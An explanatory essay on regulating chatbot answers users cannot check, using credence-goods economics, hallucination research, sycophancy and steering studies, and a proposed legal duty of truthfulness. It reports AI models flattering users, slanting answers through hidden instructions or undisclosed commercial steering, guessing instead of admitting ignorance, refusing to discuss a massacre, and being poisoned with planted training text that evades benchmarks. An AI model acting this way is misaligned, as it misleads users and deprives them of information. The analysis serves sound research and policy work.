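# How regulators can address harms from chatbot outputs that users cannot check

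## What it means that a user cannot check an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text. People ask them about illness, law, money and politics, often with no good way to tell whether an answer is wrong or biased towards someone else's interests. Consumer protection has long relied on buyers to notice a bad product, complain and go elsewhere. Lawmakers and courts in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China are now working out what should happen when buyers cannot tell that a product is bad. Their options range from a legal duty of truthfulness to leaving the matter to competition.

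In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a question from Reddit about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) at once, twice a day. The model approved the plan, reasoning only that the two doses add up to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. But a single dose should not exceed 1,000 mg. A reader who checks the answer line by line finds no mistake, because the sum and the daily limit are both correct. The answer is wrong because it leaves out the single-dose limit, and a user who knew that limit would hardly have needed to ask.

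The researchers collected 230 such questions, most of them from Reddit, about two common painkillers and graded eight models' answers against the printed drug labels. The models gave the right verdict (yes, no, or not enough information) on 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions. Answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. Most of the models were small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about the best chatbots of late 2026, and the kind of mistake matters more here than how often it occurred.

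### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A provider, meaning the company that builds a language model or offers it to the public as a chatbot, first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text. The trained model then writes replies one token at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities for what could come next. True statements are often the probable ones, but nothing in this step checks whether a statement is true. Next, people rate sample answers, and the provider adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters who cannot check a claim tend to give higher ratings to the version that sounds right.

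The model receives two more inputs when the chatbot is in use. The provider writes instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally never sees. A deployer, an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own service, such as an airline's help desk, can also write them. Many chatbots also search the web and feed the pages they find into the model. These pages can vary in quality. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions in Thai, Copilot cited the British health service and a university pharmacy faculty, but also Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the same study cited no sources.

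*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines billing, where the provider can observe the whole process but the user sees only the output. Business customers usually pay by the token, so a provider could overcharge them by reporting the word "Damascus" as four tokens when the model generated two. The answer would read the same either way, so the customer could not detect the false count, let alone prove it.

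Faults in chatbot answers include hallucination, sycophancy and hidden steering. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of research, cites a study of AI-generated hospital discharge summaries in which 6% contained plausible but inaccurate material and 3% added medicines that nobody had prescribed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. For example, a person who writes that a second dose must surely be fine by now becomes more likely to read that it is. Hidden steering means tilting answers toward an aim that the user did not ask for and does not know about, such as making a sale or promoting a political view. A concealed instruction to favour one pharmacy chain is an example.

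### Four reasons why checking fails

A user checks an answer by comparing it with their own knowledge, a reference work, a second opinion, or what happens next. This comparison can fail for four reasons, and the kind of help the user needs depends on the reason.

The most familiar reason a user cannot check an answer is that they lack the expertise. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a language model over the records of 277 patients in the north-west of England and had a clinician grade the results. The system flagged a problem for every patient who had one, but got all the problems and all the proposed remedies right for only 46.9% of patients. A lay reader could at best have confirmed that something was wrong with the prescriptions; judging the specific problems and remedies took a clinician. Pharmacy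 researchers were also the ones who caught a dangerously high dose in the output of OpenEvidence, a popular clinical AI tool, according to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a patient with medical training may not have this problem. They cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and doctors' families to undergo one of seven major operations.

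In other cases the reader could check, but checking costs more than it seems to be worth. The packet states the dose of paracetamol, and the person who asked could have read it. Checking pays only when

$$q \times L > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance, as the reader sees it, that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and $c$ is the cost of checking. Someone who thinks that one answer in a hundred is wrong, and who would lose 50 dollars by a wrong one, has reason to spend at most 50 cents' worth of time on it, perhaps two minutes. The weak point is $q$. The reader has to guess it (researchers have run many experiments on how far people rely on such answers), and an error that nobody catches never corrects the guess. Better chatbots also make checking less worthwhile. As $q$ falls more readers stop looking, and the errors that remain go through.

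The easiest check is to ask the chatbot again, but this catches few errors. Kousar and colleagues put each painkiller question to each model five times. Depending on the model, an average of 80.5% to 93.6% of replies matched its most common verdict on the question, and every model's consistency exceeded its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

Other questions have no agreed answer to check against. Informed people disagree about whether a country should admit more immigrants, or whether a tenant with a middling case should sue or settle. Even on the painkiller questions, two people marking independently from the same drug labels disagreed on 8 of the 230. Most political questions involve this kind of disagreement. A reader can still judge whether an answer presents the disagreement fairly, but only with some knowledge of the positions it left out.

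Finally, a fault may be visible only across many answers. Suppose that two painkillers are equally good and a chatbot recommends a paying sponsor's brand six times in ten. Each recommendation is sound, and only somebody who collects hundreds of them can see the bias. Differences in accuracy can also be hard to see from single answers. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* scored 240 answers from Copilot and 231 from Gemini about 20 cancer drugs. The median answer from each chatbot was 100% accurate, while the averages were 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. A patient who got one typical answer from each would have seen no difference in accuracy.

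### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they judge by using them. Clothes are a search good because a shopper can inspect them in the store, while wine is an experience good because the buyer has to drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, such as repairs and diagnoses, which have qualities that are "expensive to judge even after purchase". This definition is useful here because it includes readers who could check an answer but do not, as well as those who cannot. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, quote the definition and find all three kinds of quality in one restaurant meal. The diner knows the price beforehand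 and the taste afterwards, but never learns whether the ingredients were organic.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that the term "credence good" has come to cover two situations. In the first, customers can see how things turn out but may not know what they needed. A driver can tell that the car runs again, for example, but not whether it needed a new engine. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. A medical answer from a chatbot can combine the two, because the reader does not know what information the case calls for and the outcome may be misleading or reveal nothing about the answer's quality.

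*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models choose safe drugs. Each question about combining medicines offers three options: a drug that is irrelevant to the complaint, one that treats it but interacts badly with something else the patient takes, and a safe one. A patient who takes the second drug may well find that the complaint eases and conclude that the advice was good. The best of eight older models chose the safe drug in 38% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. Language models helped to write and grade the cases, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

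Even a person seriously harmed by a chatbot's answer may not recognise it as the cause. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old who wanted to avoid chloride, read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, when the upper limit of normal is 7.3. When Illingworth tried the man's question on four chatbots in 2026, none repeated the mistake, but their answers still had omissions that a reader cannot see.

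Users can check much of what chatbots produce. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, and anyone can read a draft letter before sending it. Some credence quality may remain even in these cases, since code that runs can also leak passwords. Chatbots are unusual because one product under one brand gives both checkable and uncheckable answers. A user who has seen a chatbot produce fifty working spreadsheet formulas has learned little about how reliable its answers on drug interactions are.

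### Why good quality may not pay

A seller who cannot show buyers that a product is good has little reason to spend money on its quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this with used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average car on offer gets worse.

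Akerlof's numerical version shows how far this can go. Let quality $x$ range evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values it at $\tfrac{3}{2}x$, so every sale at a price in between would leave both sides better off. At a price $p$, up to 2, only the owners of cars with quality below $p$ will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore $p/2$, and a buyer who can see only the average values such a car at

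$$\tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{p}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}p.$$

Whatever the price, buyers expect the product to be worth less, so nobody buys and the market disappears. Trade would resume if neither side could see the quality. The damage therefore comes from the difference in what the two sides know.

*Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), a post on an economics blog, applies the argument to chatbots. According to the post, providers know how good their models are and users do not, so users will pay only what a poor model is worth, and firms with better, more expensive models leave the market. Free trials do not help, because trying a credence good does not reveal its quality.

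The strong form of that prediction has failed, since providers do sell better models at higher prices. One reason is that users can judge some of the quality themselves, for instance in code, and outsiders publish test scores. Another is that Akerlof's buyers expect lemons and so offer less, whereas chatbot users may not be suspicious. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the same suspicion in people who have just paid a mechanic, and it persists after the repair. A fluent chatbot answer may cause no such unease. Lantzy and colleagues noted that nobody seemed to have tested whether buyers of credence goods know how little they can judge. If users do not discount for this, the market can grow even while providers invest more in the speed and polish that users notice than in accuracy.

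*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) formalizes this milder worry. Two firms each choose between a cheap model and a more reliable one that is slower and more expensive to run. A firm that offers the reliable model can buy a certificate, but only some users understand it. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both firms offer the cheap model, although society would gain if one of them offered the reliable one. The result is purely theoretical and leaves open how often those conditions hold in practice.

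Akerlof also listed institutions that repair such markets, among them guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. A brand name works because customers stop buying after a bad purchase, so they must be able to recognise one. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several remedies on 936 people who played buyers and sellers of a credence good. Requiring sellers to provide good enough quality made a large difference, but letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little difference. Competition lowered prices without making the market more efficient as long as sellers were free to provide too little. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) have since extended this experimental method to markets with AI.

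The comparison with mechanics is imperfect because a dishonest mechanic, like the sellers in the experiment, knows exactly what each customer needs. A chatbot's provider usually does not know that a particular answer is wrong but, unlike the user, it can know how often answers of that kind are wrong.

### What an institution can count

Statistics puts a number on that advantage. Take one chatbot with an error rate of $p_1 = 2\%$ and another with $p_2 = 10\%$. Someone wants to tell them apart with a test at 5% significance, which would wrongly report a difference between two equally good chatbots one time in twenty, and with 80% power, which means finding a real difference of this size four times in five. The usual formula for the number of checked answers needed from each chatbot is

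$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. Hence

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0900)}{0.08^2} \approx 134.$$

A person who asked one health question a week, and had each answer properly checked, would take more than five years to fill both samples. By then the provider would have replaced both models. Smaller samples are unreliable, because after ten checked answers there is a 35% chance the worse chatbot has made no mistakes and an 18% chance the better one has made at least one.

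The same test is a modest job for an institution. A pharmacist who spends 15 minutes on each answer can check all 268 in 67 hours, and the result is useful to every user of either chatbot. The figure of 134 answers per chatbot is a little low, because the formula is an approximation that works less well when errors are rare; a more exact calculation gives roughly 160. Smaller differences take many more answers to detect. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 4% one takes about 1,140 answers from each chatbot, and distinguishing a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's brand 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time takes about 385 from each. The test also needs many different questions that resemble those people really ask, rather than one question repeated many times.

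A regulator, a university or a consumer group can hire the expertise that a user lacks, spread the cost of checking over millions of people, and collect enough answers to see patterns. But this can't settle questions on which informed people disagree. A tester can still ask the same question about politicians from two parties and compare the replies. The comparison shows whether the chatbot treats the politicians alike, though not what the right treatment would be.

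## Grouping the harms by where they come from

An institution that tests a chatbot and finds one answer in ten wrong still has to decide whom to approach. The model may have produced an unsupported answer, an advertiser may have paid for the answer, or someone may have filled the web with false pages that the chatbot then used. Each case calls for a different remedy, so regulators need a way to sort the harms by source. Two existing groupings are partly useful, though they cover AI much more widely than chatbot answers.

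### Two existing groupings

The broader one is *The AI risk repository* from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them by cause. For each risk they recorded whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether anyone intends the outcome, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. They could classify 1,480 of the risks. The frameworks attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest unclear or due to both. Intended and unintended outcomes made up 35% each, and 62% of the risks arose after release.

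These figures count mentions in the frameworks and don't measure how likely or severe a risk is. The average framework covered only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of harm, so a regulator can use the full list to find what its own plans have missed. Slattery and colleagues also suggest matching remedies to causes, for example training requirements where human decisions cause the harm and technical standards where AI systems do.

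This matching is too coarse for chatbot answers. An invented pension rule and a flattering reply would both count as unintended, caused by an AI system and arising after release, but the provider would have to change different parts of its training to prevent each one. A provider that tilts answers towards a sponsor and a fraudster who plants false web pages would both count as humans acting on purpose, but a regulator can fine the provider and may never find the fraudster. Some harms could also be classed under either "human" or "AI". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public page, classes a risk as "AI" if it is due to "a decision or action made by an AI system", and a chatbot that follows a concealed instruction from its provider fits both that description and the human one.

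*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), drawn from two public databases. Two researchers recorded who suffered, what the harm was and which failures contributed. They practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. When a report did not make clear whether harm had followed, they assumed the worst. For instance, one chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as if the advice had been wrong.

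Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, or 60%. Malicious use alone accounted for 198, many of them deepfakes, which are faked images, recordings or videos of real people. Hallucination contributed to 56, or 11%. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the person shown in a faked video. In an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, by contrast, most of 639 incidents with AI of every kind harmed the person dealing with the system. The difference may reflect the technology or the method, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

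The main result is therefore mainly about deepfakes. When users themselves were harmed, the most common failure was hallucination, which was also prevalent among systems that produce text. Bad answers can also harm third parties. In several incidents, people gave a court false information generated by a chatbot. Li and colleagues recorded two failures in such cases, hallucination by the system and improper use by the person who had not checked its output. They considered both necessary for the harm.

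Incident databases are a poor guide to how common such harms are. Li and colleagues warn that sensational events may be over-reported and that slow-building harms rarely appear, because the databases define an incident as a single event. With credence goods, the harm may also go unnoticed, so the 56 hallucination incidents leave out cases such as a person who pays too much tax after a wrong answer and never finds out.

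### Five sources of a bad answer

Regulators most need to know who would have to act differently, so this section groups bad answers by five sources: errors by the model itself, training that rewards pleasing the user, choices by the provider or deployer, content planted by outsiders, and incomplete or leading questions from the user. All five can affect the answer to a single question, such as one about a pension.

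Suppose a 58-year-old woman in England earns £30,000 a year and has £60,000 in a former employer's pension scheme. She tells a chatbot that she plans to withdraw it all this year to clear her mortgage, and adds that this is surely sensible. A good answer would explain that a quarter of the money is normally tax-free and that the other £45,000 counts as income on top of her salary. The tax on that £45,000 would be about £14,000 at 2026–27 rates. The answer would also ask whether her circumstances are about to change.

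### Model error

Suppose the chatbot gets the tax right but wrongly tells her that her old scheme will pay the money in yearly instalments, which would lower the bill. The scheme pays only a lump sum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model is more likely to get the scheme's rules wrong than the tax rules.

Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false. Any model can do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements, and will therefore sometimes write them. In their notation

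$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements among those the model writes and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate at sorting ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are off, which is usually little after this stage. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term almost vanishes and the model writes falsehoods at about twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly, or more.

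Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. No pattern links a name to a birthday, so the model can learn a birthday only if it appears in the training text, preferably often. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The tax-free quarter appears on thousands of web pages, but the payment rules of one old employer's scheme may appear on a single page or on none.

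Kalai and colleagues attribute the chatbot's tendency to state a rule instead of admitting that it doesn't know to the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. The researchers looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

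OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model before each question how confident it should be. With a confidence target of $t$, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right gains from answering only if

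$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t.$$

At $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses one point. With the figures above, the older model would score −51 points per 100 questions and the newer one −4, which reverses their ranking, although neither model was told of such a penalty before answering. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher than both.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their account partly blames tests that other people wrote. Providers have some freedom here, as the newer model's 52% shows. The argument still held up well enough for *Nature* to publish a version of it, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

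Researchers disagree about whether providers could ever eliminate such errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". A regulator could ask for a chatbot that guesses less, but could not reasonably demand one that is always right.

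### Training that rewards pleasing the user

The chatbot might instead praise the woman's plan, describe the relief of living without a mortgage and mention in the last line that some tax may be due. Nothing in this answer is false. The same chatbot might have started with the £14,000 if asked neutrally what the withdrawal would cost.

This fault arises in the later stage of training, which relies on people's ratings. People can't rate millions of answers by hand, so the provider usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings and then uses it to adjust the chatbot. The reward model picks up the raters' habits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale*, citing work by Sharma and colleagues, notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. The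 chatbot can therefore learn to flatter users even if nobody intends it to.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how far models go along with a user. They wrote or collected 220 questions without a correct answer, on subjects from public policy and moral dilemmas to etiquette and software, and put them to six models. They first made each model choose a side several times, without any hint of the user's view. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned toward one side or the other asked for help thinking the question through. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the replying model had chosen.

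Call the score $s_+$ when the user leans towards the model's choice and $s_-$ when the user leans against it. The researchers computed

$$d = \frac{s_+ - s_-}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{s_+ + s_-}{2}.$$

A model that always backs the user scores +4 and −4, so $d = 4$ and $m = 0$. One that always pushes its own choice scores +4 both times, so $d = 0$ and $m = 4$.

On the 50 policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B stayed close to the first pattern and supported whatever view the user already held. Grok 4.6 moved towards the second. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when a user asked, so ability does not explain the differences, which Pradhan and colleagues attribute to training.

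Whether agreeing with the user is a fault depends on the question. On student debt, some would call it respect for the user's judgement, but it is harder to defend when the user is about to lose £14,000. Pradhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic chatbots left people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot. Users are unlikely to complain about sycophancy, because an answer that agrees with them feels like a good one.

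### Choices by the provider or deployer

In the third version, the chatbot explains the tax correctly and then suggests that she leave her money invested with a particular firm. It does not mention that the firm pays the deployer a commission for each new customer. The advice may even turn out well for her, but it is a sales pitch presented as an answer.

Deliberate steering of this kind takes only one line in instructions that the user never sees. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, traced a political slant to one such line. The social network X has a feature in which the chatbot Grok explains a post. X publishes the feature's instructions, including four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, so the researchers could reproduce it outside the app. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice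 and half pro-life. Grok returned three claims each time, 1,170 in all, and another language model classified each claim by which side it supported.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38. They then left out each of the four guidelines in turn. One was to offer insights "challenging mainstream narratives", and including it added about 20 points to the gap. Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The audit is good evidence that one sentence can tilt a chatbot's output, but it provides little evidence of how Grok treats politics in general, because the posts come from an old collection and concern a single subject.

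Paid promotion could work through the same channel. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion, worry about chatbots that depend on advertising and whose makers sell control over the chatbots' bias to the highest bidder. They also distinguish hallucination, which is an incidental falsehood, from strategic deception, in which a system that can produce a true answer gives a misleading one when its instructions or rewards favour it. The way to tell them apart is to change the instructions and see whether the answer changes, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did.

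A chatbot's replies may also be slanted without anyone having ordered it. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the side the model had chosen, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of all these one-sidedly critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed that it had a view in 42% of its critical replies, and Muse Glimmer in none.

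The slant can be detected in a model's internal calculations as well as in the wording of its replies. Three of the six models were open-weight, meaning that outsiders can download them and inspect these calculations. The researchers could predict from the calculations which side a model would choose, even for Ministral, whose policy advice almost always followed the user. Their predictions for Ministral were right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. When they altered the calculations to push against the model's choice, two of the three models reversed their advice. The study is limited because language models did all the scoring, the questions were in English, and each type of request used one template. Still, such a slant belongs with the provider's choices, even if nobody chose it, because the provider is the party that can measure it, train it away or tell users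 about it.

Small slants can add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues also had nine models polish people's social media posts on contested subjects, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled a network in which each person repeatedly averages their own starting opinion, with weight $\lambda$, and the opinions they see in others' posts. The AI moves every post a fraction $1-m$ of the way towards a fixed position ($m$ here is unrelated to the score above). If everyone has the same $\lambda$ and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

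$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the AI's initial effect. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $m = 0.9$ the factor is about 1.9, because people pass the tilted opinions on and the AI tilts them again. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users relying on the AI editor, the shift reached 8.9 times the initial effect. Real people might notice the edits or undo them, so these figures show what is possible and not what has happened. They do suggest that a regulator who looks only at the size of the slant in a single answer could underestimate its effect.

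### Content planted by outsiders

People with no connection to the provider can also influence a chatbot, by publishing material that ends up in its training text or that it finds when it searches the web. In the pension case, fraudsters have put up pages about a scheme that supposedly pays out a whole pension tax-free. The chatbot finds these pages and recommends the scheme, with a link.

Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text among the causes of false answers and note that later training removes some common misconceptions. The evidence they cite includes a 2025 experiment in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues, who deliberately replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. This was enough to make the model repeat more medical errors. The contaminated models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a regulator who relied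 on those benchmarks would have passed them.

Asking a chatbot the same question again can expose a guess, but it may not expose planted content. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, and a user who saw all three would have become suspicious. A planted claim can come back the same every time, and a second chatbot that reads the same pages may confirm it. Web search reduced hallucinations in several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite, but it also lets outsiders plant content more quickly than they could through the training text, which providers update less often.

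It is hard to tell from incident reports how common this is. Li and colleagues attributed 25 of their 499 incidents to poor training data, a category that includes social biases and badly cleaned text, but they did not count deliberate planting separately.

### The user's own question

In the last version, the answer is accurate, neutral and free of outside influence, but she still loses money by following it. She did not mention that she will stop working in the spring, because she did not know that it mattered. If she waited until the next tax year, when she would have no salary, the tax on the £45,000 would be about £6,500 instead of £14,000.

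Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis. In their example, a user asks a question about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers for mobile phones. Someone who sees only the question and the answer has no basis for calling it an error.

A pharmacist or pension adviser asks questions to find out what a person has left out. A chatbot can do the same, but the scoring that discourages "I don't know" also gives no credit for asking for clarification. The provider therefore shares responsibility for what the user leaves out, at least where a competent adviser would have asked.

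Users can also lead the chatbot, as the woman did when she called her plan sensible. Two people with opposite views who asked GPT-5.6 Terra the same policy question would each tend to get a reply that agrees with them. The user supplies the opinion, and training that rewards agreement determines how much weight it gets. Pradhan and colleagues gave all six models the same opinions and got widely different replies, so the user is not solely to blame.

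### Telling the sources apart

Several sources can contribute to one bad answer, and the answer often does not show which. An experimenter can find out by changing one thing at a time. If reversing or removing the user's opinion eliminates the fault, it came from the question and from training that rewards agreement. If removing a hidden instruction eliminates it, it came from the provider or deployer who added that instruction. If the fault disappears when the chatbot can no longer read a certain web page, the page caused it. If the fault remains after all these changes, it probably comes from the model itself or from something in its training text.

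Anyone can vary the question, but varying the hidden instructions or the pages usually requires the provider's cooperation. The audit of X was possible only because X had published its instructions. The table shows, for each source, who can know about the fault and act on it.

| Source | Who knows of the fault | Can one answer reveal it? | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Usually nobody at the time; the provider can measure how often it happens | Yes, to someone who knows the subject or looks it up | The provider, by training and scoring models so that guessing does not pay |
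| Training that rewards pleasing the user | The provider, if it tests for it | Rarely; comparing replies to opposite opinions can | The provider, by changing what its training rewards |
| Choices by the provider or deployer | Whoever wrote the instruction or sold the placement; possibly nobody, if the slant arose in training | Rarely; it takes many answers or a look at the instructions | The provider or deployer |
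| Planted content | The people who planted it | Sometimes, if the answer cites the page and the reader can judge it | The provider and search engines, by screening pages and training text |
| The user's own question | Nobody; the user has the missing fact but does not know that it matters | Only to someone who knows what the user left out | The provider, by having the chatbot ask; the user, with guidance on what to mention |

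## The view that providers should owe a legal duty of truthfulness

Providers can do something about all five sources of bad answers, so one proposal is to give them a legal duty of truthfulness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, looked for such a duty in European law. They found only scattered pieces and proposed a new duty.

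Providers have so far relied largely on warnings. In May 2024, Google told users of its Gemini chatbot to double-check answers with a button that searches the web for similar statements. It also warned that the button could make mistakes and that users should carefully evaluate its results. Such warnings leave the checking to users, who often cannot do it.

### What careless speech is

The three researchers use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output produced without due care for truth. Their definition has two parts. First, a chatbot must answer a question that calls for facts, in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true. Even a question about the best way to cook a steak counts, because a good answer depends on real cooking techniques.

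Second, the answer must have at least one of seven defects. It may contain false or invented statements, present only one of several schools of thought, leave out context the reader needs, or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also cite no sources, cite sources it is not based on, or summarise its sources wrongly.

This definition covers much more than hallucination. The paracetamol answer qualifies because it left out the limit on a single dose. The flattering reply about the pension also qualifies, although every sentence in it was true. The definition may even be too broad. Read literally, it would include a correct answer that Paris is the capital of France if the chatbot cited no source. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless, and they think language models will inevitably produce some careless speech. They therefore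 propose minimising it rather than banning it.

They borrow partly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech meant to convince without regard for truth. A model with no further training might fit that description, but providers do train their chatbots for accuracy, alongside helpfulness and other goals. The carelessness lies in how providers weigh these goals. Careless speech differs from disinformation because it does not require anyone to intend a falsehood.

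### Why the harm is gradual and shared

Careless speech first harms the person it misleads. If the false belief leads to an injury or a financial loss, Wachter and colleagues leave the matter to existing law. They are more concerned about the combined effect of millions of people receiving slightly wrong answers and repeating them. As with pollution, each error may be too small for anyone to complain about.

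In one of their examples, which predates chatbots, an American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up English words one at a time and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people who knew the language read the pages, so the errors stayed. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text for chatbots. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for an answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote English with a Scottish accent. They expect chatbots to help other enthusiasts write wrong entries that look more expert and last longer.

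They also expect knowledge to become more uniform. A model tends to repeat what its training text contains most often, so majority accounts of history displace minority ones. Safety training can make this worse if a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre because the subject is violent.

There is little evidence for these long-term effects. The prediction that models will get worse as they learn from each other's output rested mainly on experiments with image systems, and chatbots have kept improving since 2024 while machine-written text has spread. The loss of minority accounts is harder to rule out, because a chatbot could score perfectly on a test of facts and still omit those accounts.

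### Why existing duties rarely reach providers

European law protects a good deal of false speech. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no general right to protection from false content, and it has declined to settle disputes between historians. Duties to be truthful apply mostly to people in particular roles. Advertisers must not mislead consumers, journalists must try in good faith to be accurate, and researchers must not fabricate results. They keep these duties when they use a chatbot, so an advertiser who publishes false copy written by a chatbot is still responsible for it.

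A company that builds a chatbot for a single role might take on the legal duty attached to that role. For example, a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does much the same work as a nurse or doctor. A general-purpose chatbot may act as doctor, teacher and librarian, but its provider holds none of these positions in law. Wachter and colleagues conclude that neither the rules for platforms nor the rules for people fully cover providers. Human rights law does little to help, because it mainly binds governments, and EU product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property or data.

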